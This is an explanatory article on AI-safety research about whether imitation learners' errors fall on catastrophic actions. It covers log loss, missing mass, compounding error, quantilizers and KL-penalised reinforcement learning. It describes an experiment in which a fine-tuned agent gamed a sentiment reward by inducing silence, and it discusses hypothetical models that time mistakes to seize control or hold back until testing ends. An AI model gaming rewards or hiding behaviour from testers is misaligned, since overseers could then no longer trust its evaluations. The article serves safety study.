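# Whether an imitator's errors concentrate on catastrophic actions

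## What it means for errors to concentrate on catastrophic actions

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying an agent that already knows how, usually a person. Engineers have used it to drive cars, fly helicopters and play video games, and training a language model to continue human text is also imitation learning. A system trained this way still makes errors, which may or may not happen more often, or do more harm, where the stakes are highest.

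Where an imitator's errors fall matters because some researchers regard imitation as a comparatively safe way to build advanced AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a system that gained total control over humanity would be a very poor imitation of any human, because no human has ever done so. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky conceded that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as safe as that person, but he could not tell how quickly safety would decline as the imitation became less exact.

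### Demonstrators, imitators and the log loss

The demonstrator is the agent that supplies the example, and the imitator is the system that learns from it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats both as policies, which are rules that assign a probability to each available action given everything that has happened so far. In an example from the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, a group of people in a house with a computer are shown images, videos and sound files, and respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, whatever happens between keystrokes is the observation, and the imitator learns the group's policy. Most real cases are more ordinary. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), pointed out that object recognition systems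 copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators.

The most common way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes as a reduction of imitation to ordinary supervised learning. Developers record the situations a demonstrator faced and the actions the demonstrator took, and the model learns to predict the action from the situation. Developers usually measure how bad a prediction is with the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's action. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over the recordings.

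A model minimises this loss by matching how often people make each choice. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction seven times in ten and right the other three. A model that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, whereas one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76. But the formula ignores how much harm a mistake would do. It gives a recorded decision about a comma the same weight as one about a reactor valve, and a small probability on an action no human ever took adds almost nothing to the loss.

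The residual error is the difference between the imitator's behaviour and the demonstrator's that remains after training. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given situation, an error is any other action. If the demonstrator varies, as the driver does, the error is how much more probable the imitator makes some actions than the demonstrator does, and no single turn is wrong on its own.

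An imitator can also cause a catastrophe by accurately copying a human mistake. Yudkowsky (2015) responded to the claim that a system which predicts a human's answers will fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the human would have failed too. He agreed, "so long as nothing goes wrong". One thing that might go wrong is that people behave differently when they have not really lived through the conversation the system has simulated for them. With that proviso, the claim defines the subject here, which is the imitator's residual errors and not the human mistakes it copies faithfully.

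### The covariance term

Let s be a situation, e(s) the chance that the imitator errs in it, and c(s) the cost of an error there. The expected harm per decision is then

E[e(s)c(s)] = E[e]E[c] + Cov(e,c).

E[e] is the average error rate, and E[c] is the average harm an error would cause. Their product is the expected harm if the chance of an error doesn't depend on the stakes. The covariance, Cov(e,c), corrects for any such dependence. It is positive if errors are more likely where they would do more harm, and negative if they are less likely there. The dispute over the safety of imitators is about this covariance. Both sides can agree on the error rate, which ordinary testing measures, and on how bad the worst situations are.

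An invented example shows how much room there is for dispute. An imitator makes 1,000,000 decisions, of which 100 are high-stakes. An error does 1 unit of harm in an ordinary decision and 1,000,000 units in a high-stakes one. The imitator makes 1,000 errors, so its accuracy is 99.9 per cent whichever decisions it gets wrong.

| Errors among the 100 high-stakes decisions | Errors elsewhere | Total expected harm | Covariance, per decision |
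|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on average (spread evenly) | 999.9 | about 101,000 | 0 |
| 50 | 950 | about 50 million | about +49.9 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about −0.1 |

Harm in the worst row is 50,000 times harm in the best. Far fewer than 50 high-stakes errors would still increase harm greatly. If the error rate in high-stakes cases is ten times the average, 1 per cent instead of 0.1, the expected number of high-stakes errors rises from 0.1 to one, and total harm rises from 101,000 to about a million. A tester who draws 10,000 decisions at random will see, on average, one high-stakes decision, and will learn almost nothing about the error rate among such decisions. Even with zero covariance, when errors are spread evenly, 99 per cent of the expected harm comes from the one decision in ten thousand that is high-stakes.

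The formula needs a measure of each error's harm that excludes the consequences of later errors. Foster and colleagues use a suitable one in their treatment of recoverability. They compare the value of the demonstrator's action with the value of another action, assuming that the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards in both cases. If the gap is small for every action in every situation, the imitator can recover from any single error. A catastrophic action, by contrast, is a single action, or a short series of them, whose harm no later correction can undo, even if the demonstrator takes over. A high-stakes situation is one in which a wrong action can do severe or irreversible harm.

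The average is taken over the situations the imitator itself meets. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda remark that, in general, one mistake can lead to completely different events. Small early deviations can lead an imitator into situations unlike its training data, where it imitates less well. So the covariance a researcher measures on recordings of the demonstrator may differ from the covariance when the imitator is acting.

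### Frequency, severity and selection

The word "concentration" covers three claims that people often run together, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim in the table is that errors may be more frequent in high-stakes situations. Testing it requires separate error rates for high-stakes and ordinary decisions, each calculated as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. A collection of alarming incidents can't provide these rates because it leaves out unremarkable errors and dangerous situations that ended well.

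Errors may instead be more severe than a wrong action picked at random in the same situation. To measure this, the cost has to depend on the action as well as the situation, c(s,a) in place of c(s). Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he compared ways that a copy of a trustworthy person could be inexact. He expected little trouble from a copy that was exactly like the person but five IQ points dumber. If the copy's outputs were merely numerically close to the person's, he expected a clever adversary to defeat the safety guarantee quickly. If all one knew was that people could not tell the copy from a human, there would be no guarantee against harms that people cannot detect, such as a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) gives another case, in which the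 human plans over a limited number of steps and the imitator infers a version of the same planning process without the limit. This small error in describing the human could have large effects.

Finally, something may select or time the errors for the harm they do. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists three ways a system might still behave catastrophically after its developers have searched for bad inputs and trained it on them. Users may happen on inputs nobody tried, users may deliberately search for bad inputs with more resources than the developers had, or the system may avoid acting catastrophically when it suspects that it is in training. In the last two cases, the situations in which errors occur are selected, so an average over naturally occurring situations doesn't measure the risk. Cohen and Hutter discuss, and reject, an argument of Christiano's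 in which the imitator comes to reproduce "well-timed" mistakes whose purpose is to seize control. Such an imitator could have an excellent error rate until it made those mistakes.

### Dangerous situations and dangerous actions

Researchers have defined catastrophe in terms of both states and actions. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes catastrophic states, which an optimal agent would visit rarely or never. *Trial without Error* (2017) defines catastrophic actions as those a human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances. Under that definition, it is tolerable for a car to drive slowly while it learns, but not to hit pedestrians.

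Catastrophic actions are often available in routine situations that don't look dangerous. A surgeon about to make an irreversible cut knows the danger and slows down, which leaves a record of caution for an imitator to copy. But a driver on an empty street could swerve onto the pavement at any moment, and an office assistant clearing out old files could wipe the only copy of something by entering one wrong folder name. The human record of such work contains thousands of occasions on which the person did the harmless thing without a thought, and no visible caution. If a situation counts as high-stakes whenever a terrible action is available, then almost every situation is high-stakes and the category isn't useful. If it counts only when people would recognise the danger, some of the worst errors will be classed as errors in ordinary situations. Evidence that imitators are careful around recognised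 danger therefore doesn't show how they handle dangerous actions in routine settings.

### What reinforcement learning does to the evidence

The evidence is limited mainly because the systems people most want to know about are no longer pure imitators. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which is behaviour cloning on a vast scale with the next word as the action. They then change the model through instruction tuning, which trains it further on examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores its outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all the leading language models at the time as reinforcement learners tied to a purely predictive "base policy".

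A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the new model close to the base model. This divergence is the average, over the things the new model does, of the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for them to the base model's. The penalty is high if the new model often does what the base model almost never would. It would be safer if the base model were the human. But in an unfamiliar setting, an imitator's training doesn't rule out everything the human would never do, so the imitator gives such actions some probability, which reinforcement learning can amplify. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model gives some disastrous course of action a probability of one in a million. This is a negligible error of imitation, yet a new model that takes that course with certainty incurs a total penalty of only log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, which a large enough reward will outweigh.

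Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealised Bayesian imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the human. Once an unprecedented event occurs, some policy gets close to the maximum reward at a small total penalty, provided the reward and the event both have short descriptions. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. They also fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B by reinforcement learning and found that the base model did not readily rule out simple behaviours, which the tuned agent exploited. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say present systems are too weak to show the theoretical failure exactly.

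When an agent built on a language model does something destructive, the cause might be an imitation error, an accurate copy of a human mistake, or a habit learned through reinforcement learning. Later training may also have removed errors that a pure imitator would have made, so the agent's failures could understate the imitator's. Cohen and Hutter, who think long-term planning agents are dangerous and imitators are not, could fairly object that such failures are only indirect evidence about pure imitators.

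There are five main positions on where an imitator's errors fall and what to do about them. One is that errors concentrate in situations that are rare in the training data, including dangerous ones. Another is that the errors that matter are those found by search, by an adversary or by the imitator's own planning. Cohen and Hutter hold that an imitator's errors are mostly harmless, because training pushes it to be indistinguishable from people and a bid for total control would be a glaring departure from human behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose bounding the dangerous errors by having the imitator hand the decision to the human when its most plausible models of that human disagree. Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment*, divides the problem in two, using continual retraining for settings where no small number of decisions matters much and a separate remedy for catastrophes.

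## The view that errors gather where data are rare

An imitator with no goals and nothing to hide could still make its errors where they do the most harm, because of how it learns. The argument for this is statistical and comes mostly from the theory of imitation learning. That theory concerns average performance, not catastrophes, so applying its results to catastrophes takes an extra step.

### Wrong actions and the log loss

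Suppose an imitator has learned a person's choices perfectly, except that it moves a share x of its probability from things the person does to things the person never does. An action the person takes with probability p then gets probability (1 − x)p, so the loss on each recorded action, −ln p, rises by −ln(1 − x), which is almost exactly x when x is small. If x is one in a million, the average loss rises by about 0.000001.

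A developer can't detect an increase of this size. People's choices vary, so even a perfect imitator would have a loss above zero, and nobody knows exactly what that minimum is for real human behaviour. Removing the increase would also barely lower the training loss. Yet in a billion decisions the imitator will take about 1,000 actions that no human would have taken.

The average loss also does not show where those 1,000 actions fall. Suppose instead that the imitator is perfect except in one situation in 10,000, where it gives 1 per cent of its probability to actions no human would take. The average loss again rises by about a millionth, and a billion decisions again yield about 1,000 wrong actions, but they all fall in one ten-thousandth of the situations. The developer sees the same loss whether those situations are high-stakes or trivial.

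Log loss puts no upper limit on the penalty for giving a tiny probability to an action the demonstrator then takes. So when an imitator can't tell what the demonstrator will do, its best policy is to give some probability to every action it can't rule out. In an unfamiliar situation, those include many actions the demonstrator would never take.

### Situations missing from the record

More data about a situation reduces the need for this hedging, but some situations never appear in the data. The total probability of those situations, called the missing mass, is the chance that the next situation will be new.

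The chance that the next situation is new is roughly the share of observations so far that are one-offs, meaning situations that occur exactly once in the record. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It works because the one-offs are exactly the observations that would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the record. A situation with probability p is absent from N independent observations with probability (1 − p)^N, so the expected missing mass (the total probability of situations not in the record) is the sum of p(1 − p)^N over all situations. The expected share of one-offs is the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1), which is nearly the same. In an invented example, if 20,000 of the 1,000,000 office tasks in a record are one-offs, about 2 per cent of future tasks will be new.

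Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, trace an imitator's losses to the missing mass, which is the probability of being in a state that the data don't cover. They consider a task with H steps, a finite number |S| of possible states, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The imitator has N independent recordings of the demonstrator doing the task. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given state at a given step, the imitator can copy it exactly wherever the recordings cover that state and step, and can go wrong only where they don't. The expected missing mass at any one step is at most about |S|/N, so the imitator's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about |S|H²/N on average.

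If the demonstrator's choices in a given state vary, the bound grows only by a factor of log N, even though the imitator then has just a rough estimate of how often the demonstrator takes each action in the states it has seen. Copying the observed frequencies does as well, on average, as repeating the demonstrator's action from the first recording that reached that state, and that action is a fair sample of the demonstrator's behaviour. The loss therefore still comes from states missing from the recordings.

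A state with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^N to the missing mass, and this contribution is largest when p is 1/(N + 1). Much more common states are almost certain to be in the record, and much rarer ones hardly ever come up. Rajaraman and colleagues build their worst case from states with exactly this probability. As the record grows, the largest contributions come from rarer states. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million runs, a record of a million runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

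The theorem assumes that the imitator learns nothing about one state from another, so it can only guess in a new state. Real imitators generalise. Almost every long document given to a language model is new as a whole, yet the model doesn't respond at random. In this setting, the missing mass is therefore an upper bound on the error rate, and the true rate depends on whether new situations resemble old ones in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky gave an example in which they don't. A person can see into ten barrels, but the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" for each. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the data, but the person sees it as an obvious blunder. He expected many kinds of instruction-following AI to be unable to predict people with known reliability at all the most critical moments.

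Rewards are also limited, so that each step can lose at most 1 unit and a run can't lose more than H. A catastrophe a million times worse than an ordinary mistake fits this scale only if the ordinary mistake loses a millionth of a unit. The bound would still hold, but it would be a poor guide to the harm to expect, because it treats every missing state as if the worst could happen there.

### How one error leads to others

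The bound contains a factor of H², where H is the number of steps in the task, because an imitator's actions change the situations it meets later. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the cases a model will face come from the same source as its training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails for an imitator and showed that the imitator's errors can compound so that the total loss grows with H².

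Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step of a task with H steps. Suppose also, pessimistically, that it never recovers from its first error and loses 1 unit at that step and every later one. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and leads to a loss of H − t + 1 units. When εH is small, the expected total loss is about εH²/2, because there are H chances to err and an error loses half the task on average. With ε at 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 units for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for a task of 200. If each error affected only its own step, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

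Developers can reduce this growth by asking the demonstrator for corrections. In DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, the imitator acts, the demonstrator labels each situation the imitator reached with the right action, and the developers add these labeled situations to the data and retrain the imitator. The data then include ways to recover from the imitator's own mistakes. If the demonstrator can always recover with little added loss, the imitator's loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

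Corrections after the fact can stop recoverable errors from compounding, but they do little about the first irreversible one. In the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues construct, any action other than the demonstrator's leads to a dead end, where nothing earns a reward for the rest of the run. The imitator may question the demonstrator throughout N training runs. If it follows the advice, it collects the same data that N recordings would have given it. If it departs from the advice, it reaches the dead end, where further advice is useless. The bound is therefore no better than it was with recordings alone. The dead end is a small-scale version of what follows a catastrophic action. The result applies to an imitator that must act alone once training ends, not to one that can still hand a decision to a human.

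It is less clear whether language models suffer from compounding. Foster and colleagues showed that training with the log loss can avoid it completely if some model in the class being trained matches the demonstrator exactly. This doesn't contradict the H² bound, because the imitator in that bound learns a separate rule for each step and so has more to learn in a longer task. But no language model can exactly represent everything people write. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, without an exact match, training with the log loss can select a model whose distance from the demonstrator grows with the length of the text, even when an excellent model is available. They measure the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities the two give to whole sequences. If the best available model's distance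 is ε², the chosen model's can be of order ε²H, up to a ceiling. They also prove that no training objective that adds up a loss word by word can avoid growth of this order in general. Another method avoids it in principle but needs an impractical amount of computation. These are worst-case results, and they don't show how fast errors grow in any actual language model.

Imitation is harder still when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle. After n examples, an imitator may be within 1/n of the right angle and still never match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct a family of tasks that look easy because small disturbances die away on their own, whether or not the demonstrator is steering, and the error on the demonstrator's recordings can be made small. Yet any learning method fails on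 at least one of these tasks if it produces an imitator that ignores the past, whose average action varies smoothly with the current state, and whose random variation is of the same kind everywhere. Up to a constant factor, the imitator's error in use after H steps is at least 1.05^H times the achievable training error, until it reaches a cap. 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

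The proof again depends on a gap in the demonstrations. The demonstrator never drifts in one particular direction, so two versions of the system look identical in the demonstrations, even though the reaction that steadies one destabilises the other. When a small error pushes the imitator in that direction, the demonstrations don't show which reaction is right, and the wrong one magnifies the error at every step. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the error when the policy was run rose during training while the loss on held-out recordings fell, and that random actions did better than every policy they trained.

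An imitator can avoid this construction if its actions change abruptly from one state to the next, if its randomness depends on the state, or if it isn't limited to reacting to the current state. Robot builders do the last of these with action chunking, in which the imitator commits to several actions at a time. Ordinary behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system is unstable, so that a small push grows by itself, the factor can reach 2^H whichever imitator is used, and only different data will prevent this.

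In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) collect such data by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions, so that the record includes recoveries from small deviations. They prove that this keeps errors from growing exponentially, with no need to query the demonstrator repeatedly, and that action chunking does the same when the system is stable. On one simulated running robot, adding noise worked about as well as methods that rely on such queries.

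*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all leading robot policies now use action chunking, which commits them to several actions at a time. Its experiments suggest that this commitment isn't always what helps. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an out-of-date observation did at least as well as one that used chunking. People react with a delay, and their actions in these demonstrations were easiest to predict from what had been visible ten steps earlier. Acting on older observations also reduced the compounding of errors.

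The exponential result therefore applies to a kind of imitator that robot builders have largely abandoned. But their remedies deal with small deviations from a familiar path. Adding a little noise to the steering teaches an imitator to return to its lane, but it doesn't add examples of a child running into the road to the training data.

### Safeguards that the imitator leaves out

An imitator can also cause a disaster without taking any single action that looks wrong. In his 2015 exchange with Christiano about replacing a person's instructions with predictions of them, Yudkowsky imagined an important remark, such as an order to stop and check the backups, that the person would make in at least one of every 100 rounds of instructions. In any given round, the best guess is that the person won't make it. If the remark is missing from all 100 rounds, the result is catastrophic.

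An imitator that always picks the most likely action never makes the remark, because saying nothing has a probability of 99 per cent in every round. (Such a system isn't strictly an imitator in the sense used here, because it doesn't act with the demonstrator's probabilities, but developers often set language models to favour their most likely outputs.) An imitator that samples, with a 1 per cent chance of making the remark in each round regardless of earlier rounds, has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of never making it in 100 rounds. A person who notices that the remark is overdue becomes increasingly likely to make it, and does so by the last round.

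The difference has little effect on the log loss. Suppose the person makes the remark exactly once in every 100 rounds, with each round equally likely. The imitator that samples at 1 per cent then has a total loss about 1.0 higher over the 100 rounds than one that has learned this timing, or 0.01 higher per round. If each round also contains 100 words of other instructions, the excess is about 0.0001 per word.

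Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that the person is almost certain to speak by the hundredth round, so predicting silence at that point would be a large error that a good predictor wouldn't make. Yudkowsky answered that a system with only partial knowledge of people might well make this kind of error. He added that there might be no final round, just a gradual decline over a million simulated ones.

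The reply he anticipated is correct for an imitator that has learned the person's timing. Even if it always picked the likeliest action, it would speak by the last round. But the record contains few examples of this to learn from. With the timing described above, the person stays silent for the first 99 rounds in only one of every 100 blocks, so one recorded round in 10,000 shows what to do when the remark is still unmade in the last round. The imitator that samples at 1 per cent stays silent that long in 37 per cent of blocks, so its own omissions often put it in a situation that the person seldom reached.

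He also considered a person who makes ten checks from different angles and usually catches a problem with at least one. An imitator might reasonably predict a miss on each check, and so miss all ten. He thought this case unlikely, because a real person's misses tend to occur together, and if the imitator could fail this way, the person probably would have failed somewhere too.

### From rare to costly

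These results give reasons to expect more errors where data are scarce, but none of them is about the covariance between error and harm, that is, whether errors are more common where the stakes are high. Many rare situations are harmless, such as a request for a poem about drainage law, and some dangerous situations are common, such as driving within a few feet of pedestrians, which a driver does many times a day.

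An invented example shows how the two claims differ. An imitator makes 1,000,000 decisions, 10,000 of them in unfamiliar situations. It errs in 5 per cent of the unfamiliar situations and 0.05 per cent of the rest. It makes about 1,000 errors, half of them in the unfamiliar 1 per cent of situations, so its errors gather where data are rare. As in the earlier example, 100 of the decisions are high-stakes.

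| Number of the 100 high-stakes decisions that are unfamiliar | Expected high-stakes errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5 |

If high-stakes decisions are no more likely than others to be unfamiliar, one of the 100 high-stakes decisions will be unfamiliar. The expected number of high-stakes errors is then 0.1, the same as if errors were spread evenly, and the covariance is zero. To show that errors in rare situations are also costly, the argument must also assume that wrong actions do more harm, on average, in situations where the imitator has too little data to act correctly. If half of the high-stakes decisions are unfamiliar, for example, this assumption holds and the expected number of high-stakes errors is 25 times as large.

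The harm must also be great enough to make up for the rarity. Simchowitz and colleagues had to allow for this in their proof, which puts an upper limit on harm. If all the errors fell on rare events, the expected harm would be small however badly those events went, so the proof needed errors that compounded with a fair probability. Suppose an imitator errs half the time in situations that come up once in a million decisions, and once in 10,000 decisions everywhere else. The rare errors contribute more to the expected harm only if each is more than 200 times as harmful as an ordinary one. An irreversible accident easily meets that threshold, but a typing mistake in an unusual document is unlikely to.

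The best reason to accept the premise is that competent people avoid situations that are one step from disaster, so the data contain few of them. Recordings of a good driver include few skids, and those of a careful administrator include few partly deleted databases. An imitator that makes small errors will reach such situations more often than the demonstrator did. Compounding error therefore links scarce data to high stakes, which the missing mass does not.

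This reasoning doesn't extend to everyday dangers, such as swerving onto the pavement, because the data contain many examples of people acting safely in those situations. The imitator still gives disastrous actions a tiny probability there, which the log loss fails to remove, but this matters only because the situations arise so often. People also record some rare dangers on purpose. Airlines put pilots through engine failures in simulators, and hospitals write up their near misses. The premise is most plausible for dangers that demonstrators avoid and nobody has deliberately recorded. The share of total harm that comes from those dangers is an empirical question, and self-driving cars provide some of the most direct evidence on it.

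## The view that errors are sought out by search, by adversaries or by the imitator itself

Scarce data can explain why an imitator errs, but chance alone would rarely produce its worst errors. Some researchers worry more about processes that seek out those errors. Software may search many outputs for the highest-scoring one, an adversary may choose the inputs, or the imitator may contain a planner with its own aims. In each case, an error that is rare on average could be common where it does the most harm.

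### Choosing the best of many samples

Developers often draw several outputs from a model and keep the one that scores best on an automatic test. If a hypothetical imitator produces a harmful plan in 0.01 per cent of samples, a developer who draws 10,000 samples has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of getting at least one harmful plan. The developer will then choose a harmful plan if harmful plans score higher than harmless ones.

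The result depends on the score. If the score is unrelated to harm, every sample is equally likely to be chosen, and the chosen plan is harmful one time in 10,000, as before. If harmful plans score badly, selection makes the system safer. So the argument works only if the very highest scores tend to go to harmful plans. This is plausible when the score leaves out something people care about. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it accidentally causes a crash. The most profitable plan might be harmful even though most profitable trades are not.

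### Quantilizers

Taylor's remedy is the quantilizer, which searches less hard. It ranks the actions that a trusted source might take by their expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely the source was to take each. When q is 1, it copies the source, and as q approaches 0, it picks the best action the source could take. If the source is an imitator and q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the best 1 per cent of human-like actions.

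Let P(a) be the probability that the imitator takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. In the formula given in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Q(a) is P(a)/q for actions that score above the threshold and zero for those below it, while actions exactly at the threshold share whatever probability remains. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

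Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the imitator's. The derivation doesn't depend on the score or require anyone to know which actions are harmful. With q at 0.01, the invented imitator's harmful plans come up at most 1 time in 100, however well they score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, whereas optimising as hard as possible might leave only bad apples.

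The bound is useless once q is as small as the imitator's own chance of harm. If both are 1/10,000, for example, the top 1/10,000 of plans could all be harmful. The bound also applies to only one choice at a time. A system that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions with q at 0.1 could make some sequence of ten actions 10 billion times as likely as the imitator would, so the system has to choose among complete plans. Finally, the bound is a multiple of the imitator's harm, including harm from its residual errors. If a person would never take some catastrophic action but the imitator takes it once in 10,000 times, the bound for that action is a multiple of 1/10,000 rather than zero.

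Limiting how hard a system searches also makes it less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects such limits as unlikely to be worthwhile, because they weaken an agent's planning everywhere, not just where planning is dangerous.

### Seeking reward close to an uncertain imitator

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning for language models is a looser restraint of the same kind. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln 100, about 4.6. But a limit on KL divergence also permits policies that aren't quantilizers, and Cohen and colleagues argue that such a limit can fail badly when the base model is an uncertain imitator.

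Part of the problem is that the divergence isn't symmetrical. Training an imitator keeps the human's divergence from the imitator low, averaged over what the human does. The penalty keeps the new agent's divergence from the imitator low, averaged over what the agent does. Neither limits the agent's divergence from the human. Suppose the human never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it once in a million times. The human's divergence from the imitator is about 0.000001. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human, because it sometimes does what the human never does.

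The proof of their main theorem shows why an ideal imitator would leave such openings. The imitator gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then predicts that the human will pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible. The twin's program is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and the planning. If that code took 20 bits (an invented figure, and far too small), the twin would start with at least about a millionth of the original's weight, since 2^20 is roughly a million. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data before then can change the ratio of their weights. When it does happen, the agent can adopt the reward-seeking behaviour for a total penalty of at most about 13.9, the natural logarithm of 2^20.

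The event can be mundane, and Cohen and colleagues give the example of the first time an agent's next action is likely to send an email to the White House. The error falls at an important moment because the agent searches for reward among all the things the imitator can't rule out. The argument also depends on the premise that getting nearly the maximum reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward away from people. Cohen and colleagues draw on earlier theoretical work for that premise and do not prove it themselves.

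In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a language model played a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the teacher's base model. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive an automatic classifier judged the reply to be. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty on divergence, but it was either too weak to matter once the agent had found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built an agent whose total divergence over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) could not exceed a set limit, which was 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

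The agents found that they could get reward by saying nothing. If the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing back, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. With a limit of 20, the agent used much of its allowance early to establish the silence, then used very little more to maintain it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty exchanges. With a limit of 10, the agent could not force complete silence, but it used almost all its allowance to push toward silence and had moderate success.

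With a limit of 10, an agent can do with certainty what the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent had probably moved further from the people who produced the data than from the imitator, as the theory predicts. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the divergence per token was lower, but empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones at a limit of 10 and more frequent at 20. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teacher above the agent in 84.7 per cent of transcript pairs at a limit of 10 and 88.7 per cent at 20.

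This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can draw out behaviour that people would hardly ever show, even under a fairly tight limit. It is weak evidence about catastrophes, because silence was harmless and easy to find. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment did not test the theoretical claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. The proposed remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with one that asks the human for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the imitator in the theorem.

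### Opponents who choose the inputs

An imitator's average error rate in ordinary use is a poor measure of the risk from an opponent. For example, two imitators might each err once in a million decisions on average. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of error in every situation, while the second always errs in a fixed millionth of situations and never elsewhere. A tester who samples ordinary decisions can't tell them apart. But an opponent who discovers one of the fixed situations can make the second imitator err on every attempt, while making the first err would take about a million attempts on average.

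The average error rate measures how often errors occur by accident, but an opponent's success depends on how hard they are to find. Rare errors may be easy to find if they follow a pattern. An opponent also chooses which errors to look for, and has no reason to look for ones that do little harm. In the notation used earlier, the expected harm from one attempt is close to the largest value of e(s)c(s) among the situations the opponent can find and bring about, not its average over ordinary use. The opponent can then repeat the attempt against every copy of the model.

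For this reason Taylor and colleagues (2016) prefer guarantees that would look extreme in most uses of machine learning, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. They consider a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. Such guarantees are very hard to obtain, and not every imitator needs one. The argument is much weaker where outsiders cannot influence what the imitator sees.

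Testing is a poor guide to what an opponent will do, because an opponent has a reason to hold back until testing is over. *Embedded Agency* makes this point and extends it to adversaries that a system's own optimisation might produce, but only once that optimisation was powerful enough. Such an adversary could arise within the imitator itself.

### Imperfect copies with aims of their own

Yudkowsky raised his version of this worry in response to Christiano's proposal for capability amplification. Under the proposal, many copies of an imitated person would each work on part of a problem, developers would train a new model to imitate the whole group, and the process would repeat. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that it is much easier to check that an output does X than that it does only X, as with the Rubik's Cube program that also sends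 phone signals.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem, but he thought imitating someone exactly was harder than outperforming them. He argued, for example, that it is harder to build a Go player that scholars can't distinguish from the master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. So a system that could imitate people almost exactly would probably be smarter than they are, and dangerous unless someone had already made it safe. A weaker system would be less dangerous but would imitate people less exactly.

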